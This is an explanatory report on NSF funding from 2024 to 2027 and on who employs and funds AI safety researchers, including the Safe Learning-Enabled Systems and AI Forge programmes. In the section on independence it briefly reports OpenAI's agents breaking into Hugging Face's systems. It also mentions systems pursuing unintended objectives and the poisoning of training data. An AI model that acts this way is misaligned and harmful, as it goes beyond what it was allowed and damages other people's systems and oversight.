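# Public science funding and the move of AI safety research into companies

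## Who pays for AI safety research and where it is done

AI safety research is the effort to make AI systems reliable, controllable and harmless, and to test whether they are. It includes alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Safety researchers work at companies, universities, nonprofits and government institutes. The balance among these employers matters because a few companies, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, train the most capable models, and someone outside those companies has to be able to check their safety claims.

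In the United States, university research on AI safety has relied on public grants, especially from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of university computer science. A common worry is that shrinking grants and fewer doctoral places push safety research into companies and leave too few people outside them to check the companies' work. This is plausible, but it combines several claims that could be true or false separately, and testing them requires knowing roughly who does the research now and who funds it.

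### Four kinds of employer

Anthropic is an example of a company that does AI safety research. Its safety researchers can study a model while it is still being trained, using the training data and internal records, and can change how the next model is trained. People outside the company have no right to this access or influence. Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describe AI research moving generally from universities to private laboratories, which have the data, computing power and engineers.

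At Northeastern University in Boston, David Bau leads a group of about a dozen people who work on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Groups like his train researchers through the doctorate, and a tenured professor can spend ten years on a question with no commercial demand. Chesterman and Loy trace the authority of universities to practices such as peer review, open methods and professional autonomy, which let scholars judge a claim without deferring to political or commercial power. They also concede that universities increasingly struggle to examine or reproduce proprietary models.

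METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, measures what new models can do and what risks they carry. It works with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which would probably not let a rival do the same job. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher, founded METR in 2022. It had 35 staff in August 2026 and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report. Few university departments could pay a professor that much.

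The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government. It can draw on what the security services know about threats, and it reports its findings directly to ministers. It also funds research, most visibly through the Alignment Project, which combines public, corporate and charitable money.

These categories overlap. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who studies the relation between AI safety and AI ethics, lists both Carnegie Mellon University and Google DeepMind as employers on the same paper. Anyone counting researchers by employer has to decide which category to put people like her in.

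### How a grant pays for people

The university usually pays an American professor's basic salary, but almost everyone else in the group depends on money the professor raises. The professor writes a proposal to an agency such as NSF, reviewers rank it against others, and the agency makes an award, typically for a few years. The award goes to the university, which keeps a portion for buildings and administration. The professor uses the rest to pay for doctoral students' stipends and tuition, postdocs' salaries, equipment and computing time.

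Most people paid from a typical grant are therefore not professors. The Institute for Research on Innovation and Science (IRIS), a consortium at the University of Michigan that collects payroll data from its member universities, found that research funding supported 132,779 people at those universities in fiscal year 2025. Students made up 42.8% of them and faculty 20.5% (IRIS, 2026). On awards from NSF, the agency that matters most to computer science, the student share was 58.3%. It was 32.8% on awards from the National Institutes of Health, which pay for many more laboratory staff. These figures are only a rough guide to a computer science group, because they cover every science and probably count undergraduates on hourly pay as students.

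When an award ends early or a renewal fails, the people with the shortest appointments are affected first. Tenure protects professors, and universities usually try to keep students who are halfway through a doctorate, often by moving them to paid teaching, which leaves less time for research. The easiest way to save money is to admit no new students the next year. This is also the hardest cut to notice, because doctoral places that were never offered don't appear in any list of layoffs. It reduces the supply of trained researchers five or six years later, when the students who weren't admitted would have graduated.

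Safety groups in universities are small, mostly between three and fifteen people, so a single award can carry a large part of one.

### How many researchers

No official body counts AI safety researchers. The fullest public list by organisation is McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a post that estimates the field at about 600 full-time equivalents in technical research and another 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. (A full-time equivalent is the work of one full-time person, even if several people share it.) Sorting the active groups in the post's technical table by employer gives the following breakdown.

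| Kind of employer | Technical staff, 2025 | Share | Largest entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofits | 259 | 43% | METR 31, Apart Research 30 |
| Universities | 131 | 22% | Stanford Center for AI Safety 20, David Krueger's group 15 |
| Frontier companies | 90 | 15% | Anthropic 40, Google DeepMind 30 |
| Other companies | 73 | 12% | Goodfire 29, Conjecture 10 |
| Government institutes | 51 | 8% | UK AI Security Institute 50 |

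By these estimates, companies do not dominate, and nonprofits have nearly twice as many researchers as universities. But the estimates are rough. McAleese looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn presence and publications, then made what the post calls an "intuitive guess". He initially listed Apart Research twice, once at 10 and once at 40, until a reader noticed. Another reader pointed out that McAleese's estimates for past years keep rising as he finds people he had missed, and inferred that the true current total may be 50 to 100% higher, or 900 to 1,200 technical researchers. McAleese fairly replied that part of the revision came from a change of method, but he acknowledged that the new list also included more organisations. Another commenter, on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, thought dozens of organisations were missing.

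The company rows are the weakest. McAleese included only teams that work full time on safety or interpretability, and acknowledged that large companies may have many more people who do this work some of the time. Six months later, the Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, gave a "rough estimate" of about 373 people in safety-oriented roles at four companies, or 3.4% of their combined workforce. Around 200 of them were at OpenAI, where McAleese counted 15, and two or three were at xAI.

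If OpenAI had grown from 15 to 200 safety researchers in half a year, someone would have remarked on it, so most of the gap between the two counts must come from how they define a safety researcher. Replacing McAleese's 90 with Olson's 373 raises the frontier companies' share of the field from 15% to 42%, which would make them the largest employer. That comparison is unfair to other employers because it applies a broad definition to the companies and a strict one to everyone else. The true share probably lies between the two figures, but nobody can say where with much confidence.

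In spring 2026 the training programme MATS hired a contractor to compile a more thorough census, which aimed to find every organisation in the field and estimate its staff and budget, mostly from public information. The census was still unpublished when the contractor wrote *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* (2026), a set of notes mainly useful for showing what goes wrong in such a count. Some funders appear on the staff lists of three or four organisations and so are counted several times, while contractors may be missed entirely. Organisations that work only partly on AI safety are also hard to count, such as Non-Trivial, a scholarship programme that puts perhaps 10 to 25% of its effort into AI risk. Safe Superintelligence, a company with about 50 employees and $3 billion raised, has a name that suggests all its staff belong in the count, but it had published only a 217-word manifesto and a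 link for job applicants, which is too little to confirm this.

University safety research is also hard to count because it is unclear which work belongs to the field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,780 papers on AI safety with 1,775 on AI ethics. For ethics, they used the complete proceedings of two conferences. Safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they started from an earlier collection and added work, much of it preprints, from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. They found that the two fields share concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. A professor who works on transparency may well be doing safety research without being on any list of safety researchers. If so, the table's figure for universities is too low as well.

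### How much money

Charitable spending is easier to track than headcount because funders tend to announce it. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* cites an early estimate from the Centre for Effective Altruism that all spending on AI safety in 2017 came to about $9 million. The rows of Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest from a platform that also makes grants, add up to about $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026.

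Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for more than half of the 2026 figure. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It says it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the training of new people in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, having committed $352 million in August alone (Coefficient Giving, *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, 2026). Some of the total will be spent over several years, including $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a nonprofit technical laboratory.

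The other rows are less reliable. Manifund expects $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, but by November 2026 the foundation had not published a list of the safety-related grants it had been finalising since June. The $200 million for Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, comes from a hiring page that Longview has since taken down. Some money appears twice because a large funder gives it to a smaller one, which then gives it away. The direction of change is hardly in doubt, but the $1.85 billion figure is a forecast with a wide margin of error.

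These figures also group the money by donor, and no comparable estimate groups it by recipient. Much of it goes to nonprofits. FAR.AI, for instance, announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that its commitments for 2025 came from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, among others. Some goes to universities: Schmidt Sciences, which concentrates on academic research, spent $10 million on AI safety in 2025. The bulletin omits most public grants and everything that companies spend on their own staff. For a sense of scale, employing 373 people at METR's top advertised salary would cost about $190 million a year, excluding computing power, which may well cost more.

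### The claim, link by link

With that background, the worry about public cuts can be laid out as a chain:

1. Public money for university research falls.
2. Because it falls, people or projects move to companies.
3. Because they move, outside scrutiny of the companies weakens.

Outside scrutiny means that people a company does not employ examine its models, practices or safety claims. Any one step can fail even if the others do not.

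Public funding may fall less than people would expect from the headlines. A president's budget request, even one with deep cuts to NSF, is a proposal that Congress does not have to follow. However, NSF can make fewer awards even when Congress keeps its appropriation flat, and students are paid from those awards. Safety research might also escape a cut that hits the rest of computer science. In autumn 2026, NSF and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, were inviting universities to apply for AI safety grants.

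If public funding does fall, the people who lose it could join a nonprofit, stay where they are on a charitable grant, move abroad or leave research, rather than join a company. Nonprofits currently seem to have plenty of room for researchers. Barnes told Business Insider that METR can already raise the money it needs but lacks people, according to 金融界. Coefficient Giving is trying to recruit staff from frontier companies to found new organisations. These openings don't help a 22-year-old who wanted a doctoral place and did not get one, since METR is looking for people who can already do the work.

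Scrutiny might hold up even if researchers do move to companies. A university group that never had access to a company's unreleased models was not examining them, so its disappearance would mean losing some useful science but perhaps little direct oversight. Scrutiny would weaken if companies stopped giving outsiders access to their models, even if every professor stayed in post.

The hardest step to establish is that lost funding moves researchers into company jobs, because the same people face both a push out of universities, such as a lost grant, and a pull toward companies, such as pay and computing power. Industry's share of AI researchers was growing well before the recent cuts, so pull alone can produce a good deal of movement. Nobody can directly observe whether a researcher who left would have stayed had the grant come through, but push and pull should produce different patterns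 of departure. If push is at work, departures should cluster among people who lost awards, soon after they lost them, and some of those people should move to places that pay no better. If pull is at work, people should also leave well-funded groups, and they should leave when companies are hiring. Both can also affect the same move, since a lost grant may determine when a researcher leaves and a company's offer may determine where they go.

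Share and amount are also easily confused. Suppose companies went from the 163 technical staff in McAleese's table to 400, universities grew from 131 to 150, and everyone else stayed the same size. The university share would drop from 22% to 17%, and one could truthfully report that safety research was moving into companies, even though universities were doing more of it than before. The absolute amount is the better test of the argument about public cuts, because a cut that pushes people out should leave universities with fewer of them. Share still matters to scrutiny in one way, because if companies produce far more models and safety claims while the number of outside researchers stays flat, each claim gets less attention.

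### What independence means

Independence here means that a researcher can choose the question, obtain the evidence and publish the answer without the approval of the company under study. A researcher employed outside that company may still lack this freedom. Assessing it means asking who chooses the research question, who controls access to the model, the data or the records, who can stop publication, and who pays.

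A doctoral student on an NSF grant can study an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter. The student and the professor choose the question within the terms of the grant, taxpayers fund the work, and no company can refuse access or block the paper. Few research arrangements are more independent, though this one covers only models that a company has decided to release. A safety researcher employed by a frontier company may see far more and be just as honest, but the company influences what the researcher studies, what they can access, whether the work is published and how it is funded.

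Most outside work on frontier models is only partly independent of the companies that build them. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI brought in two outside organisations to investigate, and a researcher from Redwood took part. Redwood is funded by philanthropy, chiefly from Coefficient Giving, so it did not depend on OpenAI's money to operate, but OpenAI controlled the investigators' access.

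Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects new AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy of all kinds if Anthropic and OpenAI complete their planned stock market listings. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that the budget for independent scrutiny of AI companies would then rise and fall with those companies' share prices. By default, Coefficient Giving donates any stake it acquires in a for-profit AI company to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that its policy grants do not affect the value of its own holdings. This addresses the funder's conflict of interest, but donors' wealth would still depend on AI shares, and a crash could cut the budget for scrutiny just when the companies were under most pressure to save on safety.

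## The National Science Foundation's budget, 2024 to 2027

The chain of events begins with a fall in public money for university research. For NSF in fiscal year 2026, there are four quite different figures for this fall, all of them correct, because they describe successive stages between the president's proposal and the award of grants. The president asked Congress for a cut of 57%, and Congress enacted one of about 3%. NSF's managers then planned budgets for six research directorates that were 16% below their level of two years earlier. By mid-September, the agency had made 28% fewer awards than at the same point in 2025.

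### What presidents asked for and what Congress enacted

NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) includes a history of requests and appropriations. The amounts below are in billions of dollars, and the last two columns show the accounts that matter most to universities.

| Fiscal year | Requested | Enacted | Research account | Education account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 11.35 | 9.06 | 7.18 | 1.17 |
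| 2025 | 10.18 | 8.83 | 7.18 | 1.17 |
| 2026 | 3.90 | 8.75 | 7.18 | 0.94 |
| 2027 | 3.96 | undecided | undecided | undecided |

Congress gave NSF less than the Biden administration requested for 2024 and 2025. The Trump administration's requests for 2026 and 2027 were each for less than half of NSF's existing budget, but Congress gave NSF far more than requested for 2026.

The research account, which pays for most university grants, received $7,176.5 million in each year from 2024 to 2026, so the small decline in NSF's total budget came from other accounts. In 2025 NSF could not spend $234 million meant for building research facilities, because the White House left that money out of an emergency designation it sent to Congress. In 2026 Congress restored the construction money but cut education by a similar amount and NSF's running costs by $93 million. The 2026 cut was 3.4% if the missing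 construction money is counted in the 2025 budget, and 0.9% if it is not.

Widder (2026), in *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation*, calculates that the 2026 appropriation is worth about the same as the 2006 one after inflation, and about 14% less than the 2020 peak. Public funding was therefore stagnant throughout the period in which AI companies grew, long before anyone proposed a 57% cut. Widder has advocated for NSF throughout his career, but the history supports his complaint that Congress repeatedly promised to double the agency's budget and never did.

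Congress has not yet set NSF's 2027 budget. On 13 May the House Appropriations Committee voted 32 to 28 for a bill that includes $7 billion for the agency, according to *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF* (2026), a notice from the American Educational Research Association (AERA). That would be a 20% cut. Senate appropriators did not publish a draft until 12 November. It would give NSF about $8.83 billion, a modest increase, as McKenzie (2026) reported in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*. A stopgap law funds the agency until 11 December, and negotiations were still under way in late November, according to *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, an analysis by the Stand Up for Science Foundation, an advocacy group.

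For 2026, the House bill also had $7 billion for NSF and the Senate bill had $9 billion, and the two chambers settled on $8.75 billion. Splitting the difference in the same proportion for 2027 would give NSF about $8.6 billion. A cut as large as the one requested looks very unlikely, and even the House's 20% cut would be a surprise.

The stopgap also blocks, for now, a rule that would give political appointees control of science grants. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, proposed the rule, as Kovac reported in *House passes stopgap bill that pauses changes to federal science grant-making process*. *The Week of Nov 23, 2026* (2026), a newsletter from the American Institute of Physics (AIP), notes that no other law blocks the rule, and that the Senate's drafts for the full year neither repeal nor explicitly pause it. The rule could take away some of the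 independence that public grants give professors, even if total funding stayed the same.

### Education money in the research column

The administration wants to abolish NSF's separate education account and pay for education programmes out of the research account. In its 2027 request, NSF restated earlier years as if this had already happened, which makes it easy to go wrong when comparing research budgets across these years. Its summary table puts the research account at $8,114.75 million in 2026, which is the $7,176.5 million that Congress enacted for research plus $938.25 million for education.

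Mixing the two versions makes funding appear to have been cut when it was not. *Analysis of the Final FY 2026 CJS Appropriations Bills* (2026), by the Consortium of Social Science Associations, shows the research account falling by 14% in 2026, from $8,348.5 million to $7,176.5 million. The account did not actually change, because the earlier figure includes education and the later one does not. The analysis also lists education separately, so its rows for 2025 add up to $10.2 billion, although the total it gives is $9.06 billion.

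The same mistake can make a cut look smaller. The 2027 request includes education in its $3,409.45 million for research. Compared with the $7,176.5 million in the 2026 law, which excludes education, this looks like a cut of 52%, but the like-for-like cut is 58%.

### What the 2027 request would do to computing

The request would cut the budget of the directorate for computer and information science and engineering (CISE), which funds most academic computing research, from $932.7 million in the 2025 plan to $346.3 million, a fall of 63%. Funding for shared infrastructure, which is part of that budget, would fall by 29%, while the remainder, for grants and other activities, would fall by 69%, from about $797 million to $250 million.

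The request would cut AI by a smaller percentage than NSF's budget as a whole, and it names AI and quantum information science as its two "Frontier Initiatives". NSF's spending on AI across all directorates would fall 32%, from $965.2 million to $655.2 million, but AI's share of the agency's annual budget would grow from 11% to about 17%.

This would do little to help a safety researcher in a computer science department. Even if CISE spent its entire $346 million on AI, at least $309 million of the AI money would have to go through other parts of NSF, such as the engineering and technology directorates. The equivalent minimum in 2025 was $32 million. NSF says the AI initiative includes workforce training, data sets for scientific discovery and test beds for bringing products to market. A department could therefore lose most of its ordinary computing grants even though AI was a government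 priority.

In 2025, NSF expected to fund 5,800 of 32,200 research grant proposals, or 18%. It estimated that under the 2027 request it would fund 2,100 of 31,100, or 7%. The median grant would rise from $154,200 to $175,100 a year. If the count also includes fellowships, equipment and conferences, the success rate would fall from 19% to 8%. Some accounts mix the two measures and report a fall from 19% to 7%. At a 7% success rate, a professor who submitted two proposals a year would wait about seven years on average for one to succeed, which is longer than most doctorates take and longer than the usual wait for a tenure decision.

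Congress is unlikely to enact any part of the request. The request could still have an effect by creating uncertainty, since a student deciding in April whether to accept a doctoral place doesn't know what Congress will do in January. But computing has not lost the $586 million that the request would cut from CISE.

### How NSF divided the same money in 2026

Congress gives NSF one sum for research, and the agency's managers divide it among the directorates in a spending plan. The research account was the same in 2024 and 2026, so comparing the plans for those years shows what the managers changed. Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, found that the six directorates built around scientific disciplines, including CISE, lost a combined $860 million, or 16%. Funding fell 40% for the social sciences, 27% for biology, 22% for geosciences and 17% for engineering.

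In the agreement accompanying the 2026 appropriation, Congress told NSF that no directorate should fall more than 5% below its 2024 level. Agencies usually follow such instructions, but this one is harder to enforce because Congress put it in explanatory text rather than in the statute. All six directorates ended up below the floor.

CISE therefore lost more than 5%, and the other figures allow a rough estimate of how much more. Applying Widder's percentages to the 2025 budgets of the social sciences, biology, geosciences and engineering accounts for about $625 million of the $860 million. That leaves a cut of about $235 million for CISE and the mathematical and physical sciences, or about 9% of their combined budget of about $2.5 billion. Since the mathematical and physical sciences also lost at least 5%, CISE is unlikely to have lost more than about 17%. This puts computing's planned cut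 somewhere between $50 million and $160 million, though the estimate is crude because it applies changes measured from 2024 to budgets from 2025. A cut of that size would be damaging, but it is a small fraction of the cut in the request.

The directorate that gained was Technology, Innovation and Partnerships (TIP), which NSF created in 2022 to turn research into products and industries. Its budget rose 46%, from $618 million to $901 million. By Widder's figures, that gain accounts for only a third of what the six directorates lost, although the title of his post calls TIP "a subtraction". Most of the rest went to Integrative Activities (a budget line for work across the agency), administrative support and polar programmes.

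Money that moves to TIP is less likely to reach a university. About 80% of NSF's research and education money goes to colleges and universities, whereas the law required 41% of TIP's 2025 budget to go to small businesses. TIP's largest new venture is X-Labs, a $1.5 billion initiative that NSF announced in May 2026. It will support perhaps half a dozen organisations of full-time researchers and engineers, each working on a defined technical problem for a limited time. Each X-Lab would receive $10 million to $50 million a year, paid as it reaches agreed milestones, under a contract exempt from the rules for ordinary NSF grants. Even $10 million a year would pay for about 65 median-sized research grants.

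An X-Lab could work on AI safety, and it would be neither a company nor a university department. But a lab that employs full-time staff to meet milestones will probably train fewer doctoral students than 65 professors who each have a grant.

Mervis reported in *NSF Slashes Research Programs to Support New Tech Initiative, Insiders Say* that on 18 June 2026 the head of a unit in the mathematical and physical sciences told staff that their budget for the year was 30% below its 2025 level of about $260 million. Congress had passed the appropriation five months earlier, and little more than three months of the fiscal year remained. Programme officers were also told in a memo to withdraw recommendations for awards already in the queue and not to tell the applicants. Mervis's sources suspected that the money was going to X-Labs, which the 2026 appropriation does not mention. NSF declined to comment.

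### Fewer awards

By late June 2026, NSF had made about half as many awards as it had a year earlier. Some of the gap was due to delay, because programme managers hesitate to recommend proposals before they know their budgets, and the gap narrowed over the summer. Quinn (2026) reported in *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* that NSF had made 6,200 awards by 17 September, compared with 8,600 at the same point in 2025 and more than 10,000 in each of the four years before that. By then, NSF had practically stopped making awards for the year, according to Grant Witness, a group that tracks federal research grants. The agency last made so few awards in the early 1980s.

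Two things happened at once to produce this number, and they have different consequences.

NSF used to fund many grants in annual instalments, but according to its staff, it now mostly has to pay the whole amount at the start. Suppose a programme has $6 million a year and each of its grants is worth $200,000 a year for three years. With instalments, it can start ten grants every year while paying for the second year of ten older grants and the third year of another ten. If it switches to paying for new grants in full, each one costs $600,000 up front. In the first year, the programme still owes $4 million on older grants, so it has $2 million left, enough to start three new ones. Once the older grants have run out, it can again start ten a year for the same $6 million. The change therefore produces a sharp dip in new awards and then a recovery, while professors who already hold grants lose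 nothing. NSF is also paying off some older grants early, which should make the dip deeper and shorter.

NSF also spent less. By mid-September it had committed $6.3 billion, compared with $8.1 billion a year earlier. Paying grants up front cannot explain the drop, because it would if anything use up money faster. Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026), quoting the New York Times, reports that NSF withheld $1.4 billion over the year, about a fifth of its main research budget. This probably overlaps with the $860 million that the six directorates lost in the spending plan, so the two should not be added together.

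NSF has not lost the withheld money. Quinn notes that the agency did not have to return it to the Treasury when the fiscal year ended on 30 September, so it may still reach researchers, but it is less clear where it will go. The suspected spending on X-Labs would account for only part of it, since $1.5 billion over six years is $250 million a year, unless NSF pays for the labs in advance as well. According to 文 (2026), *美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少*, a Chinese summary of *Nature*'s report, an anonymous NSF employee told *Nature* that most of $1 billion held in a central account was for "Grand Research Challenges" in fields such as advanced materials and AI. If so, some AI researchers could get money back in 2027, though for objectives that NSF sets.

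New awards fell in every NSF directorate, including computing, but the declines varied so much that the agency's average is a poor guide to any one field. The social sciences directorate, which the administration wants to close, had made only 84 awards by late August, about 11% of its usual number, mainly in subjects like AI, cognitive neuroscience and decision-making. Within the mathematical and physical sciences, physics lost much less than astronomy and materials science (Zhang 2026, *Astronomy, Materials Science Awards Plummet at NSF*). In May, *Top U.S. science funder slows research grants to universities* (Garisto 2026) reported signs that NSF was also limiting grants to certain universities, for reasons nobody could establish.

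A computing group would therefore have had a harder time getting a new grant in 2026 than in 2024, but how much harder is unclear. The planned cut of 5 to 17%, combined with the dip in new awards from paying grants up front, could easily have reduced the number of new computing awards by a quarter or more. AI's favoured position could have made the drop smaller.

NSF has also cancelled existing grants, stopping projects that were already paying students and postdocs. The large wave of cancellations in 2025 fell mainly on education programmes and on research that NSF connected with diversity or misinformation, and courts later ordered the agency to restore some of the grants. Computing lost comparatively few, so few AI safety researchers can have been affected. This limits the evidence on whether lost funding pushes researchers into companies, because a cancellation affects a known person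 on a known date and would provide the cleanest test. If cuts pushed safety researchers out of universities, it was mostly through failed proposals and positions that nobody advertised, which leave much less evidence.

### The administration's reasons and the replies

The 2027 request justifies its cuts by citing a "constrained fiscal environment" and says that NSF will concentrate on technologies with strategic value. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told lawmakers in July 2026 that overall federal research funding would decline in 2027. The $5 billion pledge is for using AI in science, not for studying whether AI is safe.

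NSF's leaders also argue that the agency should fund science differently. In September, Brian Stone, who was performing the duties of the director, set out this argument in *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science* (Stone, 2026). He promised grants of five years or longer for exceptional researchers, quick decisions on short proposals for exploratory work, and "Golden Tickets" that let one reviewer rescue a proposal the rest of the panel dislikes. He wrote that universities remain "indispensable" but that some goals need new kinds of institution, such as X-Labs. He put more emphasis on backing individual scientists and specific goals than on sustaining university departments. Stone also noted that industry and philanthropy play a growing role in research, which is true of AI safety.

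Five-year grants would suit safety research because they match the length of a doctorate, and a reviewer with a Golden Ticket could back an unfashionable idea about alignment. In August NSF opened 12 new calls for proposals worth more than $1.5 billion, which Stone said would allow the longer awards. The agency tied these calls to White House guidance issued in July 2026, *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation*, whose main goal is investment in foundational research. But that guidance sets priorities for the 2028 budget, and it came out after NSF had cut its programmes for 2026.

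In mid-September 2026, NSF's spending was $1.8 billion behind the previous year's pace. A shift to fewer, larger and longer grants does not adequately explain this gap, because with the same budget it would have reduced the number of awards but kept spending steady. NSF told *Nature* that it was focusing on longer and larger projects, but did not directly answer the question about withheld money.

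Neal Lane, who directed NSF under President Clinton, said it was unprecedented to withhold so much of the agency's budget in one year. Julia Phillips objected to moving money from discovery to applied work, on the grounds that new technology comes from discovery. She is a former member of the National Science Board, which oversaw NSF until the White House dismissed all its members in April 2026. Scott Delaney of Grant Witness said the shortfall meant "fewer scientists doing less science".

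The appropriators' response matters more because they control the money. Senators responded to the 2026 plan in the report on their 2027 draft. They rejected the closure of the social sciences directorate, set requirements for releasing funding opportunities on time and complained that the administration had ignored the 5% limit. House appropriators included few such protections in their version and accepted the merger of education into the research account. Stronger instructions may help, but what happened in 2026 suggests that Congress can defend NSF's total budget much more easily than it can control how the agency uses it.

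NSF may also struggle to spend whatever funding it gets. Widder estimates that the agency has lost about a third of its staff since January 2025. Its acting head leaves at the end of 2026, and the nomination of Jim O'Neill as director has stalled in the Senate after the chair of the responsible committee opposed him. According to AIP, a vote will probably have to wait for the next Senate, which Democrats will lead.

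### What the figures cannot show about safety

None of these figures separates AI safety from the rest of computing. NSF's summary tables divide the budget by directorate and broad priority, with a line for AI but none for AI safety. The AI line is a poor substitute because spending on data sets and workforce training could raise it even in a year when no safety researcher won a grant. Counts of awards by directorate are also too broad, because CISE funds databases, networks and computing theory as well.

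Someone could total NSF's AI safety awards by searching titles and abstracts for words such as "alignment" or "interpretability". As with counting safety researchers, it would be unclear whether to include borderline cases, such as a grant on robust machine learning. The search would also miss every proposal that NSF rejected, and those are the ones that matter after 2024. The clearest evidence comes from the few programmes that NSF and other agencies have set up specifically for AI safety, because all of their awards can be counted as safety funding.

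## Two American programmes for AI safety

In February 2023 NSF invited universities to apply for grants under Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a programme devoted to AI safety. It took its last applications in January 2024. In June 2026 NSF joined the Pentagon's DARPA in launching AI Forge, which also pays universities for safety research but does so for national security, with frontier companies as partners. This suggests that public funding for AI safety changed form rather than disappeared.

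### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

NSF planned to spend $20 million on the programme, half in fiscal year 2023 and half in 2024. Its computing directorate, CISE, ran the programme in partnership with Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and Good Ventures, the foundation of Open Philanthropy's main donors. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for it. If that was the whole charitable contribution, taxpayers were to provide the other $15 million over two years, less than 1% of CISE's budget.

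A learning-enabled system is one in which some parts learned their behaviour from data. Applicants had to show how they would establish that the whole system was safe, which takes more than showing that its learned parts are usually accurate. Under the terms of NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), the call for proposals, every application needed four sections. For a self-driving car, they might have covered the following:

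1. **Components:** which parts of the car learn, such as the network that spots pedestrians in camera images, and why they suit the task.
2. **Rationale:** what "safe" means, in plain English but precisely enough to measure. The standard might be that the car stops in time for all but one pedestrian in ten million.
3. **Safety plan:** the conditions under which the standard holds, such as daylight and dry roads, and a technique for establishing how far the car meets it.
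4. **Validation:** how the researchers will test that technique in simulation, on prototypes and on a real or small-scale car.

If an application was missing any of these sections, NSF rejected it without sending it to reviewers. Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years. Larger ones could receive up to $1.5 million over four years, but had to include experiments on an actual system.

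These requirements suit a car better than a chatbot, because nobody has a precise, measurable definition of a harmless answer. NSF conceded that proving a system safe for every possible input might be impossible, and accepted experimental evidence as well as mathematical proof. It also welcomed methods for examining a model's internal logic. It listed a system "competently achieving unintended objectives" among the dangers, which is close to the central worry of alignment research. It excluded projects that would improve safety only by making a system more accurate, and all research on defending systems against attackers.

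NSF chose the projects through its usual peer review. A programme officer and, typically, three to ten outside experts read each proposal, and the officer then recommended to a division director whether to fund it. Staff of the two charities could observe the process and read unsigned reviews, but NSF made the decisions. Charity staff could not take part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators.

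In the first round, NSF awarded $10.9 million to 11 projects at 15 institutions, an average of just under $1 million per project. In one of them, a University of Virginia project called CRASH, researchers planned to test existing autonomous-vehicle software in rare but realistic situations that might make it fail, then improve the software to prevent the same failure from happening again. Ordinary road tests find such failures slowly because a car can drive for years without encountering the situation that causes one.

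Only two of the 11 projects were plainly about generative AI. Researchers at Harvard planned to develop mathematical assurances that systems such as ChatGPT would not stray from their intended behaviour, and a team from UCLA and the University of Illinois planned to test and enforce safety limits on what AI programs generate. The others dealt with robots, vehicles, power grids or general methods of machine learning. The projects were useful safety research and trained people who could later work on frontier models, but little of the research examined what frontier companies were building.

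NSF planned to spend another $10 million on the second round. It has since archived the call, but this is weak evidence of a cut, because the programme had only two deadlines and the second fell a year before the Trump administration took office. The timing is still awkward for the professors involved, because three-year projects from the first round were due to finish around autumn 2026, when new NSF awards were unusually scarce. The four-year projects should finish about a year later.

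### How AI Forge works

AI Forge began as a recommendation in the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan called for a programme led by DARPA, working with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's unit for testing AI models. CAISI has since changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after President Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". Giella (2026) describes the order in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

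In January 2026 DARPA held a workshop with eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. The participants agreed on the problems that the programme should tackle, and DARPA's *AI Forge*, the resulting report, sets out 15 of them in three groups:

- **Interpretability:** making the behaviour of AI systems understandable to the people who operate them. One challenge is to find the cause of a failure that appears only after a long series of interactions, without seeing inside the model. Another is to generate explanations automatically, which carries the danger that they will be fluent but untrue.
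- **Control:** keeping AI systems within the limits that their operators set, and correcting them when they stray.
- **Adversarial robustness:** keeping systems reliable when someone is deliberately attacking them, for instance by planting harmful examples in their training data.

DARPA argues that companies neglect these problems because solving them brings no immediate commercial payoff. That is plausible for military certification or for systems that must work under enemy attack, but less convincing for interpretability, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the start-up Goodfire all employ people to study.

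DARPA published the report on 1 June 2026 and gave universities three weeks to describe what they could contribute. Its request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026), allowed each university only one response, authorised by a provost or similar official. DARPA also asked whether the university could handle classified work and sign a government subcontract within 30 days. A university with an established defence contracts office could more easily say yes to both.

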